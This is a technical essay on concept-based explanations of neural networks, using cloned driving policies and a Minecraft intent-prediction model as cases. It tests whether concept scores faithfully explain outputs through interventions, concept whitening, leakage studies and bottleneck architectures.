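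Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, compare the concepts with the model's own outputs instead:

MCE = inf_q RMSE(f, q ∘ C)

C(x) is the concept representation of input x, q is any function from that representation to an output, and RMSE is the root mean square error over the inputs. An MCE (model completeness error) of 0 means the concepts are enough to recover every output. If braking counts as 1 and not braking as 0, the error for A is 0. For B, the best prediction is its braking rate in each case, 0.95 with an obstacle ahead and 0.0125 without. This gives an error of 0.14, compared with 0.40 for the best prediction that ignores the obstacle. By this measure, too, the obstacle seems to account for most of what B does.

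Kůr and colleagues also prove that concepts predict the output well if the layer they came from can be accurately reconstructed from them and small changes to that layer cause only small changes in the output. This guarantee is useful for discovered concepts, which often come with a way of reconstructing the layer. But an accurate reconstruction also includes anything in the layer that the rest of the network ignores.

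### From prediction to explanation

It is tempting to conclude that concepts explain an output because they predict it. The full argument needs four premises:

1. On the recorded timesteps, the concept scores predict the model's output.
2. If they predict it there, they would still predict it if someone changed a concept and left everything else alone.
3. If the output follows the concept through such changes, the output depends on the concept.
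4. If the output depends on the concept, the concept explains the output.

Premise 1 holds for B at 98% of timesteps. Premise 3 is close to a definition of dependence. Premise 4 is reasonable if a partial explanation is enough, since the output may also depend on other things.

Premise 2 is false. At 190 of the timesteps, an obstacle is ahead and B is braking. If we remove the obstacle from the image at any of these timesteps without changing the driver's previous action, the concept predicts that B will stop braking, but B keeps braking. The obstacle's presence provided almost all the information needed to guess B's action only because the driver's behaviour made it correlate with her previous action.

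Higher accuracy doesn't make the argument sound. If we leave out the 20 timesteps at which the driver has just started or stopped braking, the obstacle predicts B's action perfectly, but premise 2 is still false. Those 20 timesteps are the most useful evidence because "it repeats the driver's previous action" predicts B's action correctly at all of them and "it brakes because of the obstacle" at none. Sharkey and colleagues list explaining unusual failures as one way to validate a hypothesis about a network, and B's braking one timestep late is such a failure.

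A concept bottleneck makes a version of premise 2 true by design. Knab and colleagues describe the design as assuming that the output is independent of the input once the concept scores are known, so the scores are still enough to predict the output after someone changes one by hand. The design doesn't guarantee the same for the concepts the scores are named after, because a score can carry information beyond its named concept (leakage). Jacovi and Goldberg warn more generally that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs to be verified, and that such models should face the same tests as any other.

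### Setting a score by hand

A concept intervention, such as the radiologist's change to the "bone spur" score, directly tests whether a score affects the output. An ordinary network has no separate score for each concept, so an experimenter has to move its internal representation in the direction associated with the concept, or copy in part of the representation from another input (activation patching).

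Lee and colleagues distinguish between changing a concept in the input to see how a neuron responds and changing the neuron to see how the output responds. Setting a score by hand is a test of the second kind, so it can show that the score affects braking but not that obstacles affect the score.

Suppose B's "obstacle" probe has learned to detect the driver's previous action. When the experimenter sets the probe's score to 0, B's internal representation becomes similar to what it would be if the driver hadn't been braking, and B stops braking. This shows only that whatever the probe detects caused the braking, but the experimenter may conclude that the obstacle caused it. If the probe had instead detected information from the image that B doesn't use, setting the score to 0 would not have changed B's behaviour.

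The same test could show why the self-driving car stopped beside the traffic cone. If the car would have driven on with the score for "approaching a stopped vehicle" set to 0, the high score faithfully explains the stop, even though there was no such vehicle.

### Changing the concept in the input

To find out whether an obstacle itself affects the clone, we have to add or remove one. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the average causal effect of a concept C on a model f as

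CaCE(C, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here, I is the image, g is the process that produces images, and E_g is the average over those images. do(C = 1) means making the concept hold while leaving the other concepts unchanged, which is different from selecting images where it already holds.

In the recorded data, clone B brakes at 95% of timesteps with an obstacle and 1.25% of those without, a difference of 0.94. Now suppose we edit the images to make two versions of the data, one with an obstacle at every timestep and one with no obstacles, and leave the driver's previous actions unchanged. B brakes at 20% of timesteps in both versions, so the causal effect of obstacles on its braking is 0, compared with 1 for clone A.

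Goyal and colleagues found a similar contrast in a network trained to distinguish horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training pictures, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Changing a bar's colour did not change the network's answer, so the causal effect of colour was 0. But colour scored 1.0, the maximum, on Kim and colleagues' measure of importance, which is based on concept activation vectors. When the colours were evenly balanced, both measures were 0.

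The result depends on what g includes. If the road had been clear throughout, the driver wouldn't have braked and B would have had no braking to repeat. Obstacles therefore cause B's braking indirectly, through their effect on the driver. Editing the image while keeping her previous action fixed removes this indirect effect. Both effects are real, but editing the image is the right way to test whether B responds to obstacles visible in it.

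A simulator can render the same scene with and without an obstacle, which gives the obstacle's exact effect on the clone's actions. With real photographs, someone has to cut out the object or edit the image with a generative model. Goyal and colleagues used a generative model and warned that it can learn the correlations in the data, so an edit meant to add bicycles may also add cars. If the clone uses past frames, the edit also has to be consistent across frames.

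Goyal and colleagues point out that mutually exclusive concepts can't be changed one at a time. In the Minecraft data, for example, switching off "up to 3 minutes" means switching on another interval of mission time. It makes more sense to compare the model's output for two particular intervals.

The average effect can also be small when the output depends strongly on a concept. In the example where the model outputs 1 if an odd number of concepts hold, changing any one concept always changes the output. But the change raises the output as often as it lowers it, so the average effect is 0. The share of timesteps at which the output changes is therefore worth reporting too.

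### Which interventions to average over

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats the result of an intervention test as an average over stated sets of inputs and interventions, so changing the interventions changes the claim. For example, a test that randomly replaces each part of an explanation's internal state with probability 0.1 measures whether the explanation survives mild changes. Raising the probability to 0.5 makes the changes much more severe. Similarly, a test that removes obstacles only on empty motorways would be weak evidence about busy streets.

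Asiaee also gives the number of interventions needed for a given precision. For an outcome scored between 0 and 1, the average will be within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An experimenter needs 738 interventions to estimate, to within 5 percentage points and with 95% confidence, how often removing the obstacle changes the action. This assumes that the experimenter draws them independently and chooses the number in advance, rather than stopping when the result looks good. The 200 braking timesteps in the example come from only 10 runs, so they provide much less evidence than 200 independent draws would.

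Averages of this kind suit the graded view of faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg recommend. They expect any explanation simpler than the model to be wrong for some inputs, so they want to know how faithful it is for a particular task or kind of input. An explanation of a clone's braking could be faithful enough to use for daytime driving but not for driving at night.

### Interventions that create impossible states

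Setting a score by hand can produce an internal representation that no real input would produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common intervention methods all moved representations away from the natural ones. Some published experiments multiply a feature's strength by as much as 15.

Even copying a value from one natural representation to another can have this effect. Suppose the representations of some class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its highest point gives a point about 1.41r from the centre, well outside the disc.

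Grant and colleagues built a small network to show why intervening on representations can mislead. It has three units and outputs "yes" if any of them is active. Natural "yes" examples activate either unit 1 or unit 2, and natural "no" examples activate none. The experimenter takes two "no" examples and adds the average difference between the "yes" and "no" representations, which is a common way to switch on a concept. Both examples change to "yes", but in one of them the only active unit is unit 3, which is never active for natural examples. So although the result seems to confirm how the network recognises the class, the intervention has revealed something the network can do that may be irrelevant to what it normally does.

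Changing a concept score can put the network in a state that no real input would produce. This does no harm if the unnatural part of the representation doesn't affect the rest of the network, or if the claim is only that changing the score can change the output. But to support a claim about why a cloned policy brakes in ordinary driving, the experimenter needs evidence that the intervention works through the same units as natural inputs do.

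An intervention that looks harmless in one context can also have effects that appear only in others. In an extended version of the small network, the same change produces "yes" in some contexts and a third answer in others, including some where the network wouldn't give that answer without the change. Since nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend repeating interventions in different contexts and reporting how far each one moves the representation from those that occur naturally.

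However, interventions should not be limited to natural states, because their purpose is to separate things that usually occur together. If an obstacle ahead and a driver already braking always occurred together in the recording, any test that separated them would have to use a combination the clone had never encountered.

In the two-clone example, the road is clear at the first timestep after each run, but the driver's previous action was braking. Removing the obstacle mid-run creates the same combination, so it is a fair test as long as the edited image looks natural. The recording already contains 10 such timesteps, and B brakes at all of them while A brakes at none. Experimenters should look for timesteps like these before they intervene, although real recordings may contain too few to settle the question.

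## Aligning a model's internal axes with concepts

To set a concept score by hand, an experimenter has to know where the network stores the concept. Experimenters can find this location with a probe after training, or choose it in advance with concept whitening, which reserves an axis for each concept. In *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara applied concept whitening to a network that predicts where Minecraft players are heading, which they described as a novel use of the method. They reported higher accuracy as well as readable explanations. The published description doesn't readily account for the gain in accuracy, and some of the explanations refer to things the network had no direct access to.

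### Whitening the layer

Let z be the layer's representation of one timestep (a list of d numbers) and μ its average over the data. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each axis varies and which axes rise and fall together. Whitening subtracts the average and multiplies by a matrix W:

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Afterwards, every axis has a variance of 1 and no two axes correlate. Many matrices achieve this. Chen and colleagues use W = D Λ^(−1/2) Dᵀ, where the columns of D are the eigenvectors of Σ and Λ contains its eigenvalues. Multiplying by W converts the data to uncorrelated coordinates along the perpendicular eigenvectors, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and converts back to the original axes.

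Take a layer with two axes, each with variance 2, and a covariance of 1 between them, so Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The data vary most along the diagonal (1, 1), with variance 3, and least along (1, −1), with variance 1. Whitening shrinks the first direction by a factor of √3 and leaves the second alone, which gives

W ≈ [[0.789, −0.211], [−0.211, 0.789]]

Chen and colleagues tested whether concept whitening keeps unrelated concepts apart in a network that classifies scenes. They measured the cosine similarity between the network's representations of examples of different concepts, which is 1 if the representations point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average was about 0.74 in the ordinary network and 0.05 with concept whitening. Using an extra loss instead of whitening to train one axis to classify each concept still gave an average of about 0.74, so a network can distinguish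 concepts without giving them separate directions.

### Rotating the axes

Whitened data have the same variance in every direction, so rotating the axes leaves the data white. Chen and colleagues use this freedom to choose a matrix Q whose columns q₁, q₂, … are the new axes. If mⱼ is the average whitened representation of concept j's example set, they look for the Q that solves

maximise Σⱼ qⱼ · mⱼ, subject to QᵀQ = I

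Suppose the examples of two concepts have average representations of (2, 0) and (0, 2) after centring. Multiplying by W turns these into (1.58, −0.42) and (−0.42, 1.58). If we rotate both axes by an angle φ, the components of these averages along their own concepts' axes add up to 3.15 cos φ. This sum is largest when φ is 0, so the best rotation is the identity.

Neither concept lies wholly on its own axis. An average example of the first concept scores 1.58 on its own axis and −0.42 on the other, so a negative score on the second axis may only reflect the presence of the first concept. The two averages were at right angles before whitening but are 120° apart after it, because whitening decorrelates the layer's axes over all the data and does not decorrelate the concepts themselves. Rotation cannot correct this because it preserves angles.

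In the Minecraft data, some mixing is unavoidable. Every timestep falls into exactly one of the four intervals of mission time, so the averages m₁ to m₄, weighted by how often each interval occurs, add up to zero. Vectors with a weighted sum of zero can't all be at right angles to one another unless they are all zero. The same goes for the three briefings. If the briefings were equally common and the layer separated them equally well, an average example of one briefing would get some score on its own axis and minus half that score on each of the other two.

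Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict for concepts that often occur together, such as "airplane" and "sky". They suggest giving each group of related concepts several axes that can correlate with one another but not with the axes of other groups.

### Alternating between prediction and alignment

Training alternates between two steps. In the first, Q stays fixed while gradient descent adjusts the rest of the network to reduce the prediction loss. In the second, everything else stays fixed while Q moves towards better alignment. An ordinary gradient step would distort Q so that its columns were no longer perpendicular, so Chen and colleagues use an update that preserves this property:

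Q ← (I + (η/2)A)⁻¹ (I − (η/2)A) Q, where A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

Here G is the gradient of the alignment loss (the negative of the sum above) and η is the step size. They run this step after every 20 batches of training data, while Oguntola and colleagues run it after every five passes through the data.

The alignment step can only rotate information that is already in the layer. Unlike the concept loss in a bottleneck, it doesn't train the earlier layers to detect a concept. If the layer contains no information about the clock, no choice of Q will produce an axis for it.

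The Minecraft paper's formula for the concept scores also seems to contain a mistake. In Chen and colleagues' method, the score for concept j is the j-th coordinate of the rotated representation, qⱼᵀψ(z). Oguntola and colleagues define ẑ = Qᵀψ(z), which has already been rotated, and then give the score as

aⱼ = qⱼᵀẑ

The printed formula applies the rotation twice. Suppose the correct axis for concept 1 is at 45° to the original one, and a whitened example of length 1 lies along the correct axis. The example should score 1 on that axis and 0 on the other, but the formula gives 0.71 and −0.71.

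The paper's alignment objective also applies the rotation twice. If the code followed both formulas, training could produce a Q that rotates only half as far as it should. The published scores would then match the labels even though the axes that feed the rest of the network did not. This may be just a notation error, since the paper refers readers to Chen and colleagues for the algorithm.

### Beliefs, desires and actions

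The Minecraft network is one part of a larger model of the player, based on the everyday idea that people act on beliefs and desires. The model has three parts:

- The belief model updates the grid of block probabilities, b, after each observation.
- The desire model takes the grid and predicts an intent, z, which is the position the player means to reach.
- The action model takes the grid and the intent and returns an action, such as turning left, opening a door or treating a victim.

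Only the desire model is a neural network. The belief model is a fixed rule, and the action model is A*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths. Oguntola and colleagues chose this design because, if all three parts were networks trained together, nothing would force the numbers passed between them to represent beliefs or intents.

The design makes the desire model harder to train. The log contains the player's actions but not their intents, and gradient descent can't work backwards through A* from a wrong action to the intent that caused it. So Oguntola and colleagues train a second network, the inverse action model, to infer the intent from the grid and the action. It approximates

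p(z | b, a) ∝ p(a | b, z) · p(z | b)

The procedure has five steps:

1. For each recorded grid, sample intents from the positions where the grid shows a victim or a door. The probability of each is inversely proportional to its distance from the player.
2. Run A* towards each sampled intent to get an action.
3. Train the inverse action model to recover the intent from the grid and that action.
4. Run the trained model on the players' real actions and take intents from its output, combined where possible with the place the player next reached.
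5. Train the desire model to predict these intents from the grid alone.

Suppose there are two doors, 2 and 6 steps from the player. The sampling rule gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. If the path to the near door starts with a right turn and the path to the far door with a left turn, then a left turn identifies the far door. If both paths start with a left turn, the action doesn't distinguish between them, and the inverse action model will still rate the near door three times as likely. That preference comes from the researchers' assumption about distance, not from the player. The place the player next reached can correct it, but any explanation of the desire model still describes a network trained partly on inferred intents.

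### Accuracy with different concepts

The missions take place in a damaged building with 34 injured victims. Ten are critical and die after 5 minutes, and the rest die after 10. At every timestep, the network predicts which room the player will visit next or which victim they will treat next. Its most frequent prediction between one visit and the next counts as its answer.

Oguntola and colleagues held out 20% of the trajectories for testing, which is 15 missions. They trained whitened networks with three sets of concepts, either from scratch or starting from the parameters of the finished network without whitening:

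| Concepts with their own axes | Accuracy, trained from scratch | Accuracy, started from the finished network |
|---|---|---|
| None (no whitening) | 73.0% | n/a |
| 3 field-of-view concepts | 41.2% | 54.9% |
| Field of view and 4 time intervals | 69.2% | 77.9% |
| All 10, including the 3 briefings | 84.0% | 84.1% |

They conclude that shaping the representation around the chosen concepts improves prediction, and that choosing good concepts is important. But the method, as described, gives the concepts little opportunity to affect accuracy. The network doesn't receive concept labels when it makes predictions, and during training the labels only determine the rotation Q. A deconvolution follows the whitening layer, and because it is linear before its activation function, it can undo any rotation. Networks with 3, 7 or 10 aligned axes can therefore represent the same functions.

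Whitening itself may help a little. Chen and colleagues' network scored 72.26% at identifying malignant skin lesions with concept whitening and 71.65% without it, and they suggest that whitening may have acted as a regulariser, which discourages overfitting. That effect can't explain the differences between the Minecraft concept sets, because all three networks used whitening. Accuracy fell by less than 0.5 percentage points when Chen and colleagues went from 3 concepts to 9 in their scene network, but rose by 42.8 points when the Minecraft network went from 3 to 10.

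The repeated changes to Q may have disrupted the later layers, with some networks recovering better than others. The code may also have differed from the published description, for example by letting the alignment step train earlier layers. The paper gives a single accuracy for each setting, without the variation between training runs, so one bad run could also be the cause. The small test set adds further uncertainty. If accuracy varied between missions with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average over 15 missions would have a standard error of about 4 points. That is too small to explain the drop to 41.2%, but large enough to make the gap between 73.0% and 77.9% unconvincing.

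A simple control would shuffle the briefings between missions and align the three briefing axes with the wrong labels. If accuracy still rose to about 84%, the meaning of the concepts couldn't be the reason.

### What the clock and briefing axes can encode

The belief grid, which has no entry for the clock or the briefing, is the desire model's only input according to the paper's appendix. It doesn't record the beeps either. If K is the number of block types, the rule that makes old information fade changes every probability b after each timestep to

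(b + ε) / (1 + Kε), with ε = 0.01

This divides each probability's distance from 1/K, the value for complete ignorance, by 1 + Kε. The paper doesn't state K, but if there are about 10 block types, the distance halves roughly every 7 timesteps, or in less than 4 seconds, and only about 0.001% of it is left after a minute. The grid therefore shows what the player has seen in the last several seconds but almost nothing about the rooms they explored earlier. Those rooms would have been the most obvious clue to how long the mission had lasted.

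The grid still gives some evidence of the elapsed time, because a living critical victim means that less than 5 minutes have passed, if dead victims look different from living ones. Oguntola and colleagues averaged the concept scores over all predictions that the player was going to a critical victim. The concepts for the two time intervals after 5 minutes had zero activation, which they connect to the victims' deaths. However, an axis that responded to the absence of living critical victims, rather than to time, could produce the same result. Alignment would favour such an axis because no critical victims are alive in the later intervals.

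There is even less evidence about the briefings. A player who knows that critical victims are worth more may behave differently, but a few seconds of what they saw will rarely reveal whether they knew. With only about 60 training missions, the network could instead learn to recognise many of them by their routes and associate those routes with the right briefing, but these associations would fail on new missions.

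We can't check this from the paper, because it doesn't report how well each axis detects its concept in the held-out missions. Chen and colleagues measured this for their own axes using the AUC, the probability that a random example of the concept scores higher on the axis than a random example without it. An axis unrelated to the concept has an AUC of 0.5. If the appendix describes the input correctly, the briefing axes would probably have AUCs little higher than 0.5 on new missions.

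Oguntola and colleagues give an example of how their explanations could be used. A player hears a beep, and the network predicts that the player is about to bypass a door. If the most important concept is "no knowledge of beep signal's meaning", an assistant could tell the player what the beeps mean. But as the appendix describes it, the network doesn't receive the beeps as input, so its prediction can't have been a response to this one.

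The same applies to the clock and the briefing. The network computes its prediction from the grid alone, so changing either of them while keeping the grid the same would not change the prediction. They can affect it only indirectly, by changing what the player does and therefore sees. Telling the player about the beeps might still be good advice, but it would be based on a guess about the player rather than a faithful explanation of the prediction.

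### Activation and contribution

Oguntola and colleagues use a concept's activation, aⱼ, as an estimate of its importance to a prediction, but activation and importance can be very different. Suppose the later layers compute 0·a₁ + 2·a₂, and the activations are a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1. Concept 1 has the higher activation, but the output depends only on concept 2.

Chen and colleagues measure importance by shuffling the scores on one axis between examples and comparing the losses:

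CIⱼ = (loss with axis j shuffled) / (original loss)

A value of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference. In the scene network, the "airplane" axis was important for recognising airfields but not bedrooms. In the skin lesion network, the axis for "age under 20" had an importance of about 1, so the network didn't rely on it. The axis for "size at least 10 mm" was more important than about three-quarters of the layer's 512 axes. The most important axis had no label. When Chen and colleagues looked at the images that activated it most, it seemed to respond to the borders of lesions, which doctors also use to detect melanoma. An explanation based only on the two labelled axes would have left out the most important one.

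Shuffling measures an axis's average contribution over many examples, so it doesn't explain individual predictions. It would still have been better than activation for judging which Minecraft concepts mattered.

Oguntola and colleagues tested whether the activations contained information about the predicted destinations. They sorted the destinations into three types (critical victim, non-critical victim, and door or other opening), then trained simple classifiers to identify the type from the ten activations. A decision tree was right 93.0% of the time and a support vector machine 92.0%.

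This tests whether concepts predict the output, which they can do even if the network doesn't use them. It is also easier than the network's own task, because the classifier only has to predict that the destination is a door, not which door. Players often head for something they can see, so the true field-of-view labels might have predicted the type almost as well. The paper doesn't report that comparison, or how often the most common type occurs, so it is hard to judge how much can be learned about the network from the 93.0%.

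The average activations are ambiguous for the same reason. "Non-critical victim in field of view" was the most active concept when the network predicted that the player would go to a non-critical victim, and "door / opening in field of view" was the most active when it predicted an opening. We would expect this if the network based its predictions on these axes, but also if the axes only reflected what was in view and the predictions came from elsewhere in the network.

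### Routes around the labelled axes

In the desire model, information about victims and doors can reach the output without passing through the whitening layer. The first half of the model shrinks the grid in three stages to a compact representation, where the whitening layer sits, and the second half expands this in three stages into a map with a log-probability for each position. Skip connections bypass the whitening layer by passing the output of each stage in the first half directly to the matching stage in the second. They help the network place its prediction precisely, since the compact representation has lost detail.

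The unlabelled axes of the whitening layer can also carry information about the labelled concepts to later layers. Whitening removes correlations between labelled and unlabelled axes, but it doesn't make them independent. Suppose an unlabelled axis is 1 or −1, equally often, when a critical victim is in view, and 0 otherwise. Its correlation with the victim's presence is zero, yet its absolute value is 1 exactly when the victim is in view, and later layers can easily compute an absolute value.

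Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, tested how much this matters for image classifiers. Their networks have concept scores, trained on labels, and a residual, made up of unlabelled numbers that can carry any other information useful for classification. They replaced each image's concept scores with those of another image chosen at random, which should sharply reduce accuracy if the classifier relies on the concepts.

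One dataset had 100 object classes, with 20 broader categories as the concepts. Each category contains five classes, so guessing the class from the category alone is right only 20% of the time, and the residual has to supply the information that distinguishes them. The other two datasets were the bird photographs and knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues used. The table gives accuracy with the network's own concept scores, then with random ones.

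| Method | 100 object classes | Birds | Knee x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separation of concepts and residual | 60% → 59% | 79% → 75% | 72% → 67% |
| Whitening | 60% → 59% | 79% → 60% | 71% → 38% |
| Minimising mutual information | 60% → 8% | 76% → 19% | 67% → 40% |

On the object classes, whitening made no difference. The classifier was almost as accurate with random concepts, so the residual must have contained the categories too. Whitening worked much better on the x-rays, where accuracy with random concepts fell to about that of a bottleneck with no residual (39%). The ten clinical concepts are nearly sufficient for grading an x-ray, whereas the object categories omit much of the information the classifier needs, which then has to come from the residual. The Minecraft concepts are more like the object categories, since "door in field of view" doesn't identify a door.

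The third method penalises an estimate of the mutual information between the concepts and the residual. Mutual information is zero only if the two are independent, so this method also detects relationships like the one with the absolute value. It made the classifiers depend much more on their concepts, but their accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on the birds and 5 lower on the x-rays than with no separation.

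A more common test, which replaces the predicted concepts with the correct ones, would have missed some of these differences. When Zabounidis and colleagues ran it on the bird concepts, whitening and mutual information both led to 96% accuracy. Only the test with random concepts showed that the whitened network could still identify 60% of the birds without useful concept scores. A network can therefore respond well to corrections even when its explanation omits most of what it uses.

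Unlike the Minecraft network, these networks learn their concept scores directly from labels and don't use Chen and colleagues' rotation. But a rotation wouldn't remove nonlinear relationships, and the Minecraft network also has skip connections that the whitening doesn't cover. The experiment suggests that whitening alone isn't enough reason to believe the Minecraft network's labelled axes drive its predictions.

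### Interventions and successors

Oguntola and colleagues left intervening on concepts to future work. They proposed to study how a predicted intent changes with a concept's activation, and then to find the closest belief grid that would produce the change.

Parts of this would be easy because the grid is simple to edit. An experimenter could delete a critical victim from the grid and see whether the predicted destination changes. They could then restore the victim, reduce its activation in the whitening layer by hand and run the network again. If only deleting the victim changed the prediction, the network would be responding to victims through a route that bypasses the labelled axis. That result would be more informative than another set of average activations.

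Members of the group later extended the approach. Li, Oguntola and colleagues (2022) moved from single players to teams in *Theory of Mind Modeling in Search and Rescue Teams*. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied concepts to policies that learn from reward alongside other agents, and found that interventions worked better when the network kept its concepts and residual separate. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026) returned to the overlap between concepts and residuals in *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*. They report that minimising mutual information between the two restores reliance on concepts without reducing accuracy, a more favourable result than in 2023.

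A network can learn to predict intentions as named concepts without whitening. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a network for Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. For each intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion from the pile, the network outputs the probability that another player has it. The environment supplies the labels, and the training loss penalises each wrong probability directly. Unlike the alignment step in concept whitening, this trains the whole network to detect the concepts. The network's predictions are the concept scores themselves, but this training doesn't by itself make a policy act on them.

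## Policies that must decide through concepts

A network can output accurate concept scores and still choose its actions in some other way. A bottleneck policy prevents this with the same two-part design as Koh and colleagues' image classifiers. The concept predictor, g, scores the observation o, and the action layer, f, uses only those scores to give each action a probability:

π(a | o) = f(a | g(o))

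If two camera images get the same concept scores, the policy gives them the same action probabilities, however different the images look. A policy whose only concepts are "obstacle ahead" and "red light" can't respond to a cyclist's raised arm unless the arm changes one of those two scores.

The list of concepts therefore has to separate the situations in which the policy should act differently. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* calls a concept decision-relevant if removing it would make an agent confuse states that require different actions. For a behavioural clone, the relevant actions are the demonstrator's. Suppose a driver brakes at 70% of the timesteps that share the same concept labels, because she is also watching brake lights, which aren't on the list. If the concept scores carry no information beyond the labels, the action layer can do no better than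 give braking a probability of 0.7 at these timesteps. The average penalty is then 0.61 per timestep, and more training won't reduce it. Adding "brake lights on" to the list could reduce it to 0.

Training can also reduce the penalty by encoding the brake lights in the two existing scores, which is less desirable. How easily this happens depends on how the engineer trains the two parts.

### Joint, sequential and independent training

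In joint training, both parts learn at once from a single loss:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log f(aᵢ | g(oᵢ)) + λ (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(gⱼ(oᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

The first term is the usual behavioural cloning loss. In the second, cᵢⱼ is the label for concept j at timestep i, and ℓ is the penalty for a score that differs from that label. The weight λ sets how much the concept labels count relative to the actions.

In sequential training, the engineer trains g on the labels, freezes it, and then trains f on g's scores. In independent training, f learns from the true labels instead and receives g's scores only when the policy is in use.

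Independent training suits corrections by hand because f learns from the same values that a person would enter. But f isn't trained on intermediate scores such as 0.4, and it can't adapt to g's systematic errors. Sequential training allows f to adapt. For example, if the score for a distant obstacle never rises above 0.4, f can learn to brake at 0.3. The demonstrator's actions influence g only in joint training. This influence usually helps to predict the actions but also lets the scores drift away from the concepts.

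*Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how far the scores can drift. Its network predicts which of seven manoeuvres a driver is about to make, using video of the road and of where the driver is looking. The dataset has 1,568 clips, each 7 to 15 seconds long. The network scores 17 explanations, such as "vehicle ahead slows down", and a linear layer predicts the manoeuvre using only those scores. The table shows the results for different values of λ. Explanation accuracy is probably the share of clips for which all 17 scores are right, and the F1 score is a more lenient measure that accounts for both missed and false explanations.

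| λ | Manoeuvre accuracy | Explanation accuracy | Explanation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.1% | 0% | 8.7% |
| 0.01 | 71.1% | 0.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 74.3% | 5.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 28.3% | 44.1% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 30.0% | 46.4% |

When λ is 0, the labels play no part in training, so the names of the bottleneck's 17 scores are arbitrary. This network still predicts manoeuvres about as well as the networks trained with the labels, so accurate predictions are no evidence that the scores match their names. The same type of network without a bottleneck was right 74.8% of the time. With fewer than 500 test clips, differences of two or three percentage points in manoeuvre accuracy may be chance.

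To produce the labels, annotators watched each clip and chose explanations for the manoeuvre the driver made. They chose "left turn coming ahead" 199 times, more than any other explanation of this kind, and always for a left turn. The resulting score is circular as an explanation, in the same way as "about to brake".

### Is a bottleneck faithful by construction?

Karuppasamy and colleagues describe their explanations as inherent to the model, in contrast to explanations that someone adds afterwards. The argument that such explanations must be faithful needs four premises:

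1. The action layer receives the concept scores and nothing else.
2. If it receives nothing else, the scores produce the action.
3. Each score measures the concept it is named after.
4. The explanation lists the scores that made a difference to this action.

If all four hold, the explanation names the concepts that produced the action.

We can check premise 1 by reading the code. The premise can fail in ways that are easy to overlook, for example if the action layer also receives the car's speed. If the action layer has a memory, earlier scores can also affect the current action, so an explanation that lists only the current scores is incomplete.

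Premise 2 is sound because the observation can affect the action only through the scores. Setting all the scores by hand therefore fixes the probability of every action, whatever the camera shows. Neither a probe nor a whitened layer with skip connections around it guarantees this.

The architecture does nothing to ensure premise 3, as the network with λ = 0 shows, and accurate scores don't fully ensure it either. Suppose the score for "obstacle ahead" is 0.99 when an obstacle has its brake lights on and 0.90 when it doesn't. Both scores are correct when checked against the labels, but the action layer can brake at 0.99 and drive on at 0.90. The score causes the braking, but the explanation "obstacle ahead" leaves out the brake lights that made the difference, which is an example of leakage.

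Premise 4 depends on how the action layer uses the scores. A high score may contribute nothing to the output, as with the activations in the Minecraft network, so an explanation that just lists the highest scores can be wrong even when the bottleneck is strict and every score is accurate.

The first two premises establish that the scores caused the output. We need evidence for the other two before we can say that an obstacle, or even the network's representation of an obstacle, caused it.

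### Predicting a driver's gap through 643 concepts

*Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2023) applied the design to recordings of human driving. Its model predicts the steering angle and the distance to the vehicle ahead. One aim was to determine whether a driver who changes this distance is responding to something on the road or has changed their preferences.

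The concepts are 643 short descriptions of traffic scenes. GPT-3.5, a language model, wrote some of them, and the researchers adapted others from human descriptions of recorded drives. No one labelled the timesteps. Instead, the score for a description s in image x is the cosine similarity between the vectors that CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, assigns to them:

g_s(x) = (u(x) · v(s)) / (‖u(x)‖ ‖v(s)‖)

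Here u converts images to vectors, and v does the same for text. A transformer, a type of network suited to long sequences, then makes the prediction from the scores for up to 240 frames.

On recordings of mostly motorway driving in the San Francisco Bay Area, the transformer that used concepts had an average distance error of 0.97 (presumably metres). When the same transformer used features from a standard image network instead, its error was 3.79. For steering, the error was much higher with concepts than with image features, at 0.70 against 0.03. An earlier model without concepts had lower errors than the concept model on both tasks, at 0.28 for distance and 0.08 for steering.

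This model fails premise 1, because the transformer also receives the history of the car's speed, its steering angle and its distance to the vehicle ahead. The recordings have four frames per second. Even if the gap is closing at 2 metres per second, it changes by only half a metre between frames, so repeating the last known distance would be a good prediction. The description of the method implies that the version with ordinary image features received the same history and still did worse, so the choice of features made some difference. But the comparison doesn't include a model given only the history, so we can't tell how much the concepts contributed.

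Another result makes it hard to attribute the policy's accuracy to particular concepts. When Echterhoff and colleagues kept a random 100 of the 643 descriptions, the distance error fell to 0.22. With a random 24, it was 3.48. They suggest that the full list contains too many near-duplicates, such as several versions of a pedestrian crossing the road. That is plausible, but a random selection would also do well if the scores served mainly as general-purpose image features and their names hardly mattered.

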